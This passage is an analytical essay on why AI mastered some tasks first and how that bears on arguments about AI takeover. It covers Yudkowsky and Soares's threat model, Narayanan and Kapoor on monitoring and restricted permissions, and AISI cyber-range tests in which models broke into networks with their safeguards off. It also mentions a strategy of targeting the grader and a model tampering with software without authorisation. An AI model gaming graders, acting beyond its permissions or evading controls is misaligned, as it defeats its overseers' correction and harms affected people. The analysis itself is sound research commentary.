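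Landgrebe and Smith wrote that people need driverless cars to have the sort of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that the important figure is the total number of serious accidents. By that standard Waymo's cars do well on city streets, though nobody can prove what one will do next. Landgrebe and Smith's argument still applies when someone needs a guarantee. But it doesn't explain which tasks machines learned first, because language and world events both involve complex systems, and machines have done better at them than at laundry.

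### Inference to explanations

The AI entrepreneur and writer Erik Larson thinks machines can follow rules and generalise from many examples, but can't reason from a surprising fact to a plausible explanation. He argues that nobody knows how to program this step. Someone whose reading lamp goes out may suspect the bulb, then notice that the street is dark too and suspect a power cut. The person has to think of the power cut, because the situation doesn't come with a list of possible causes.

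Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* quotes Larson's conclusion that "success with narrow applications gets us not one step closer to general intelligence". This is almost exactly the evidence claim. It is separate from his point about explanations, since machines could lack an ability today and still be getting closer to it.

Chess and Go fit Larson's account, because a player knows the rules and has nothing to explain. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 do not fit it, because the player has to guess what explains the changes on the screen and then test the guess. GPT-6 Astra usually did this in fewer actions than a typical human tester. Although these explanations are simpler than the ones a doctor or a physicist needs, and a player learns within seconds whether a guess is right, the model still had to come up with them.

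Larson's account fits open-ended research better. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they looked at useful, and designing a good test involves guessing why a system behaves as it does. So the ability to make such guesses seems weak and uneven in today's models rather than absent.

The claim "not one step closer" was nearly right about Deep Blue but wrong about language models. Predicting the next word is a very narrow task, yet success at it led to systems that translate, write programs and control robots.

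### Answers that are easy to check

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. Solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can confirm a finished one quickly. A new diet is the other way round. Proposing to eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment, and finding out whether this is healthy would take years. *Verifier's law* is his claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

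- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers, rather than only pass or fail them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar view. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the most predictive feature of a task is now "verifiability", which he explains as how far an AI can practise the task. To practise, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward for good ones.

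These conditions explain several cases that puzzled other writers. Anyone can see whether a robot has screwed in a light bulb, but each attempt occupies a real robot, so a developer can't check a million attempts at once. Checking a predicted protein structure used to take months in a laboratory. But Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing work beforehand, as a teacher does by preparing an answer key. Biologists had done such work for five decades by filling the Protein Data Bank.

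Language is the hardest case for verifier's law to explain. Chatbots could write a good letter of condolence before checkable rewards became a major part of training, even though nobody has a quick, objective test of one. Wei could correctly answer that a computer can instantly check a guess at the next word, but that makes the law a claim about the training task, which may teach abilities that nobody can check.

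Wei's evidence also has a weakness. He says that most benchmarks proposed for AI have been easy to check and that AI has solved them, but also that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. If so, most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if ease of checking made no difference to training.

The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which is a large exception. Proof checkers existed for decades before language models could guess well enough to learn from them. Wei does make one testable forecast, that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved within the next few years. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

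### Data about the right thing

Andreas Bender and colleagues give a broader explanation in their review of AI's record in drug discovery, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. As Shaywitz, a co-author, summarises it, AI does especially well when enough observations bear on the question, the objective is clear enough to optimise, and feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy. The feedback condition is close to verifier's law. Bender and colleagues add that even a large amount of data can be about the wrong thing.

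Public databases contain more than a million active *ligands*, molecules that bind to a target in the body, but only some thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, be safe and help the patient. A model trained on ligands can therefore become extremely good at finding more of them without leading to many more drugs.

Protein structure was unusually favourable for AI because folding works similarly across species, so data from bacteria help with human proteins. But findings about diseases such as Alzheimer's transfer poorly between species. Researchers now have hundreds of millions of single-cell measurements, but Koller points out that these cover relatively few cell types and conditions.

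The same distinction applies to driving and office work. Data from a million uneventful miles contain very little that helps a self-driving car handle a nine-foot load sticking out of a truck. An office may have every document it produced but no record of why a manager rejected a draft.

AlphaZero used no human games, but it is only an apparent exception because it could produce as much relevant data as it needed by playing itself. A more serious problem is that relevance is hard to judge beforehand. Few people in 2015 would have called a library of text and computer code relevant to moving a robot's arm, yet in 2026 language models lead a ranking of robot control systems. An explanation that depends on "relevant" data needs a way to identify that data before the results are known.

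### Eight tasks and six explanations

In the table, "yes" means that a task has the feature that makes it suitable for machines according to that explanation. Some entries are debatable, especially the "partly" ones.

| Task and result so far | Explicit rules | Stable world | No complex system | No new explanations needed | Cheap checking | Relevant data, clear goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
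| Chess: beat the champion in 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Go: beat a top player in 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure: roughly solved in 2020 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, using stored answers | Yes |
| Language: fluent by about 2023 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Mathematics: famous open problems in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
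| Forecasting: level with professionals in 2026 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Driving: parts of 14 US cities in 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Office work: a minority of projects in 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

Language is the strongest evidence against the accounts based on explicit rules, complex systems and the need for explanations. Machines became fluent before they could do research mathematics, even though mathematics has explicit rules and involves no complex system. Forecasting is the clearest evidence against the account based on stability.

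Chess and mathematics differ in only one column, yet the results came nearly three decades apart. Only Larson's account includes a reason for the delay. A chess program picks from a list of legal moves, while a proof may need a lemma that nobody has thought of. But if machines really could not come up with such ideas, they should not have achieved the later results in mathematics.

Ease of checking and the amount of relevant data best fit the order in which AI systems became good at different tasks. Both concern how much useful practice a system can get, but neither shows how similar that practice must be to the real task. If training on proofs also makes a model better at planning a project, a model can become good at a task that is hard to check and for which little data exists.

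### When practice on one task helps with another

Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist, predicted in 1984 that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. By 1998 he had become more cautious, according to Scientific American's column on AI hype. He called programs for specialised tasks such as chess "nonrecurrent engineering" and made the transfer claim, that they could not easily be adapted to other tasks.

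In a December 2025 review that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that language models trained with checkable rewards on mathematics and code puzzles "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". They learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they have worked it out. Both strategies would also be useful for tasks outside formal domains, such as planning a wedding.

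Karpathy's observation doesn't show that training on mathematics caused a general improvement. To test this, a researcher could take two copies of a model, train one on proofs and the other for just as long on something else, and compare them on legal questions that neither was trained on. A developer's best models can't provide this comparison, because the developer has trained them on proofs, programs, legal documents and much more at the same time. The success of language models with robots has the same weakness as evidence. Something in their training helped, but it might have been the programming, the images or the amount of text.

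Some recent theory explains how transfer could happen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 for individuals with the trait and 0 for the rest, and *w* is the number of offspring each one leaves. Suppose the individuals are 16 attempts at a proof, and the trait is that the model double-checks its work. Eight attempts have the trait, and six of those succeed, as do two of the other eight. If each success leaves one copy and each failure none, the average of *w* is 0.5 and the covariance is 6/16 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Dividing the covariance by the average of *w* gives 0.25, so the share of attempts with double-checking rises from a half to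 three quarters, although nobody rewarded double-checking. Real training changes the share in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

The researchers first tried this on a very simple simulated learner. They gave it a trait that the reward ignored, and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait spread when it correlated with good actions and declined when it correlated with bad ones. They then tested how accurately the equation tracks the changes in small language models. If a habit that spreads this way is useful elsewhere, training on mathematics will improve other work as a side effect.

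Whether a general habit wins depends on its competition. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models a system that can approach each task either with a general strategy or with tricks that work only for that task. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where *p* is the probability of using the general strategy, *s* is the average reward when it does, and *l* is the average reward from local tricks. Training that raises *R* pushes the general strategy up in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*). Suppose *s* is 0.6 and *l* is 0.4. If the system uses the strategy half the time, the push is 0.05. If it uses it once in a hundred attempts, the push is only about 0.002. Meanwhile the tricks are improving too, and if they catch up first, the general strategy stays rare.

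More varied training favors the general strategy over task-specific tricks when what is learned about the strategy carries over between tasks and the tricks do not. Every task then reinforces the general strategy, but only one task reinforces each trick. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, the rarer the general strategy was at the start, the more variety it needed to win. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as purely one approach or the other, and recommends experiments on small language models before anyone trusts the details.

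In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report checking it in several kinds of training. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, even when total compute stays the same.

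For example, if a developer can make only 10,000 attempts and uses them all on one game, a trick for that game gets 10,000 rounds of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 games, a trick for any one game gets only 100 rounds, but a method that works in all the games can still get all 10,000.

This theory weakens the older evidence for the transfer claim. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three board games, so training did not favour skills that would work in all of them. The chess network's failure at Go is therefore little evidence about a model trained on thousands of kinds of task. However, a strategy that spreads because it earns rewards wherever a program checks the answers can still be a poor guide to work that nobody checks. The main example in *Physics of RL* is a strategy of this kind, thinking about how the grader will score the answer.

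### Whose forecasts missed

Explanations of the past are easier to adjust than forecasts. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
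| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
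| AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Todd says that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been pretty accurate.

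The forecast about mathematics comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Other reviews have found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also fairly close on most of the other tests, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 experts on when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall. The large errors in Todd's list came mostly from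 2026, when progress in mathematics sped up sharply.

Most of Todd's measures also track tasks that a program can score, which is where verifier's law predicts the fastest progress. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, and Todd says it hasn't.

Sceptics and enthusiasts have made errors of similar size in opposite directions. Simon's chess forecast was thirty years too early, and the median researcher's date for a major mathematical problem was about 28 years too late. Enthusiasts have recently been most wrong about driverless cars, where practice is slow and mistakes can kill, and sceptics about mathematics, where a model can fail a million times overnight without hurting anyone.

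## What the record implies for arguments about AI risk

Some researchers fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Others think this is science fiction, at least for now. Both groups use games as evidence. The first points to how quickly machines became so good at them, and the second argues that the real world is unlike a game.

### Arguing from chess and Go

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would lose to an AI more competent than they are, just as they would lose at chess to the program Stockfish. The list below gives a rough version of their argument. In this list and later ones, a note marks the step that depends on whether competence carries over from formal domains to the open world.

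1. Someone who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it.
2. The same is true of a real conflict with an AI that is better than people at achieving goals in general. *(carry-over step)*
3. Developers are on course to build such an AI.
4. They can't specify its goals, which are therefore very unlikely to match human values.
5. Pursuing those goals will take resources that people need to live, so people will die out.

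The first step is sound for chess, and ratings even put a number on it. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* put the Elo ratings of the best programs at about 3100 in 2016 and those of the best people at about 2900. That gap gives the programs an expected score of 0.76 per game, and a gap of 700 points would give 0.98. Calculating these scores doesn't require predicting any moves.

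But ratings can mislead even in formal domains. Amateurs have used the ring trick to beat Go programs that are normally far too strong for them. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a chess position in which White has useless extra pieces. A person can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the rules end the game. A weaker player who has found a flaw like this may win. Nobody could practise a war against a dangerous AI the way the Go researchers practised against KataGo, but developers can look for flaws in a copy before they release it.

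The second step has a bigger problem. Chess players start with the same pieces, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, data centres and bank accounts. A good player can beat Stockfish when Stockfish starts without its queen. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large enough gap in ability would make up for a bad start. That may be true, but we can't infer it from ratings earned in equal games. They also argue that predicting the AI's exact path to victory would take someone as good at achieving goals as the AI is. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test, because showing that any particular path would fail doesn't refute it.

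Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Go, about speed. Since 2008 he had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a sudden rise in one AI's abilities to far above everything else. By sudden he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, so that no laboratory would get far ahead. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replied with this argument:

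1. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than anyone.
2. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessor and used no human games, so it did not need the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries.
3. Accumulated knowledge will be no better a barrier elsewhere. *(carry-over step)*
4. AI could therefore gain abilities very quickly in many areas at once.

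Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn it. He invited anyone who thought the open world would slow machines down to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

The evidence since then is mixed. General methods did replace hand-written knowledge in translation and many other areas. But language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they depend on accumulated knowledge far more than AlphaGo Zero did. No single laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others, either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 2025, models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. The gap then narrowed, at least until abilities jumped in spring 2026.

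Yudkowsky later wrote that his position had not gone far enough, because simple systems generalised well and improved quickly with more computing. But he also concluded that if AI can improve quickly without redesigning itself, it is more plausible that AI will spend some time above human level in interesting ways without becoming superintelligent.

### The sceptics' answers

Oren Etzioni gave his answer seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, in an interview for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*:

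1. AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions that taught it the right moves.
2. Most human learning is different. A student preparing for an exam can't study 30 million marked papers, and learns from books, advice and conversation instead.
3. Systems like AlphaGo are therefore "narrow savants", and their success does not bring the breadth of human intelligence. *(carry-over step)*
4. Human-level AI is at least 25 years away, and the existential risks are "decades away if not centuries away".

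His main example was soon out of date. He said no program could read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can, and that none of more than 780 teams had scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 a program from his own institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on such a test, and chatbots now answer questions about whole books.

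His forecast has held up better than his example. He asked fellows of the main American AI society when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense, and none of them expected it within ten years. The ten years ended in October 2026, and no single machine can play Go, cross the street and make a decent omelette, which is how he described the breadth of human ability.

Etzioni's argument is weakest where it infers the timing of AI risk from the timing of human-level AI. A machine that can't make an omelette could still shut down a hospital's computers, so the first serious danger could come before human-level AI.

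The other Scientific American article argued that machines will win at any well-defined task because a specialised device beats a generalist. That described AI well in 2016, but by 2026 the same general-purpose models were proving theorems, writing software and operating simulated robots.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, expected AI to surpass people in many fields, including hacking. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubted only that it would do so in the kind of planning that a takeover needs:

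1. An AI with long-term goals of its own would have to defeat people who have other AI systems helping them with short-term tasks.
2. The real world is chaotic, so extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer.
3. The deep, branching plans that win at chess will therefore give an AI no decisive advantage in running a company or a country. *(carry-over step)*
4. An AI with long-term goals would probably not be able to overpower people with good short-term AI.

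Their example is a choice between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be a great help and the AI executive to add little. As evidence, they cite intelligence tests the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, even though the executives earned three times as much.

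These figures show that firms don't choose their leaders mainly for test scores, but no recruit had abilities outside the human range, so the figures can't show what an executive could do with them. The point about chaos is stronger, but a planner who can't predict far ahead can still react faster than a rival and correct mistakes sooner, much as weather forecasters do.

Barak and Edelman also argued that training for long tasks is hard because rewards become rare. If each step has a 99% chance of avoiding a dead end, an attempt of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. In chess a program can go back to an earlier position and try again, but in the real world it usually can't. Models have nevertheless progressed to software tasks that take a person a week, which is much longer than most people expected but still far shorter than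 a plan that takes years.

AI systems might not need brilliant plans to take over. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that systems no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them. He reasoned that once developers had trained the first such system, they would have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies. One reply, based on Barak and Edelman's first step, is that people would have copies working for them too. The dispute then depends on whether those copies would stay on the human side, and the evidence from chess and chaos can't settle that.

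Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose prediction about forecasting has held so far, make a fourth argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI's capabilities will keep growing but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world:

1. An AI escapes human control only if it has a great deal of power, and a high score on a test gives it none.
2. Capability turns into power when a system gets access to things such as money, machines or other computers.
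3. People can keep limiting that access, through monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, however capable the system becomes. *(carry-over step)*
4. Capabilities can therefore keep rising without a loss of control.

This is the strongest of the sceptical arguments because it doesn't depend on machines failing to learn something, which sceptics have wrongly predicted many times. But it assumes that a skill shown in tests won't let a system take access that nobody gave it, and the skill of breaking into computers does allow that.

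### Break-ins and broken codes

A computer network is close to a formal domain because software determines what each command does, and an intruder can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. But a real break-in does harm immediately, so an AI system that is good at breaking into networks is dangerous even if it is good at nothing else.

AISI tests this ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one called The Last Ones, which was small, weakly defended and contained a deliberate way in. The next network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It followed many standard defensive practices, and its designers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in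 five hours* (2026) adds the times and costs.

| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attacks. But 12 attacks on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than one attack on each of 12 different networks would be.

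Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's other limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, so the results don't describe the public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if someone had already let them in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to get through.

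AISI describes the result as a lower bound, and the models did a kind of research that AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Results were more mixed in a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

Yudkowsky's point about speed fits this field well. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year, and newer models then exceeded that trend.

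Real attacks have changed more slowly. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The immediate danger is therefore that attackers can find old flaws faster and more cheaply.

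Defenders can use the same models, as Barak and Edelman expected. AISI had several models search a copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and they helped find a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But an official at the cyber security centre thinks AI favours attackers for now, because defenders can't yet let it act as freely as attackers can. If so, people with AI helpers may lose some contests, even against other people.

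Mathematical skill needs even less carry-over to matter in cryptography, because the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages rely on mathematical problems that are supposed to be impossible to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

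Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have not named any algorithm or published their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be right if an attack is too expensive for ordinary criminals but worthwhile for a government.

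AI's success in mathematics can matter outside the field even if Adam Frank is right that it means little for other sciences. These findings are mathematics, and both companies are now rushing to replace their own cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

### Persuasion, laboratories and machines

Other routes to catastrophe depend on influencing people or acting in the physical world, so more of AI's ability in formal domains has to carry over. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that greater intelligence would help much with manipulation, and gave the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. But a swindler needs to persuade only a small fraction of people. If one person in 10,000 falls for a message, sending it to a million people produces 100 victims.

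Studies show that chatbots can change minds, at least a little. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average among people who had accepted it, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training and instructions aimed at persuasion made the models more persuasive but less accurate.

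Both studies measured opinions in a survey. Changing someone's answer about a political issue is much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a password, and the participants had agreed to the conversation. The models were also a year or more older than today's. So these results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, people persuaded the machine to give away its stock.

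Evidence about laboratory work is thinner and dated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core series, not a meaningful difference. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. Models had already done very well on written biology tests, so the trial is a good example of test competence carrying over poorly to practical help, at least with mid-2025 models and people who had never done such work.

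An AI can affect the physical world without a robot body if it can break into the computers that run equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Causing damage this way is much easier than taking over production. An AI that wiped people out would still need power lines repaired and replacement chips made. Robots can't yet do that work. They are improving quickly, but they still can't reliably load a dishwasher.

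### What a wrong forecast changes

The argument that a system works only in a formal domain was reassuring about Deep Blue, which could only play chess and could not harm anyone by winning. It is still somewhat reassuring about a model that proves theorems, if the feared harm is that the model will run a secret laboratory. It is almost no reassurance about computer break-ins or cryptography, and it is less reassuring than it used to be about everything else, because one model now does so many kinds of task. When the argument does apply, it applies to a particular system at a particular date, so someone has to check it again when the next model comes out.

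Sceptics' mistakes do not prove the catastrophic forecasts right, because those forecasts depend on more than machines being capable. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

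Suppose an observer thinks a takeover requires three things: developers build AI that is more competent than people in general, its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody stops it. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. The observer then learns how wrong sceptics were about language and mathematics and raises the first figure to 90%, which brings the total to 22.5%. If the observer also decides that such an AI would be harder to stop and raises the third figure to 70%, the total is about 32%. That is a large increase, but still well short of Yudkowsky and Soares's view, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Even a total of 91% would require 97% for each step.

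A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence about the second figure, for goals. Tests of behaviour are more relevant. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that others rely on, without authorisation, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That is a bad sign for developers' ability to control their models, but it falls far short of showing that a model has a lasting goal of its own.

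An observer who stays at 12.5% still has good reason to want precautions, since few people would board a plane with a one-in-eight chance of crashing. Some precautions also make sense to people who put the chance near zero. Barak and Edelman recommend making computer systems harder to break into, because that helps against malicious people as well as any future rogue AI. Companies would likewise need to move to post-quantum cryptography even if no AI ever had a goal of its own.
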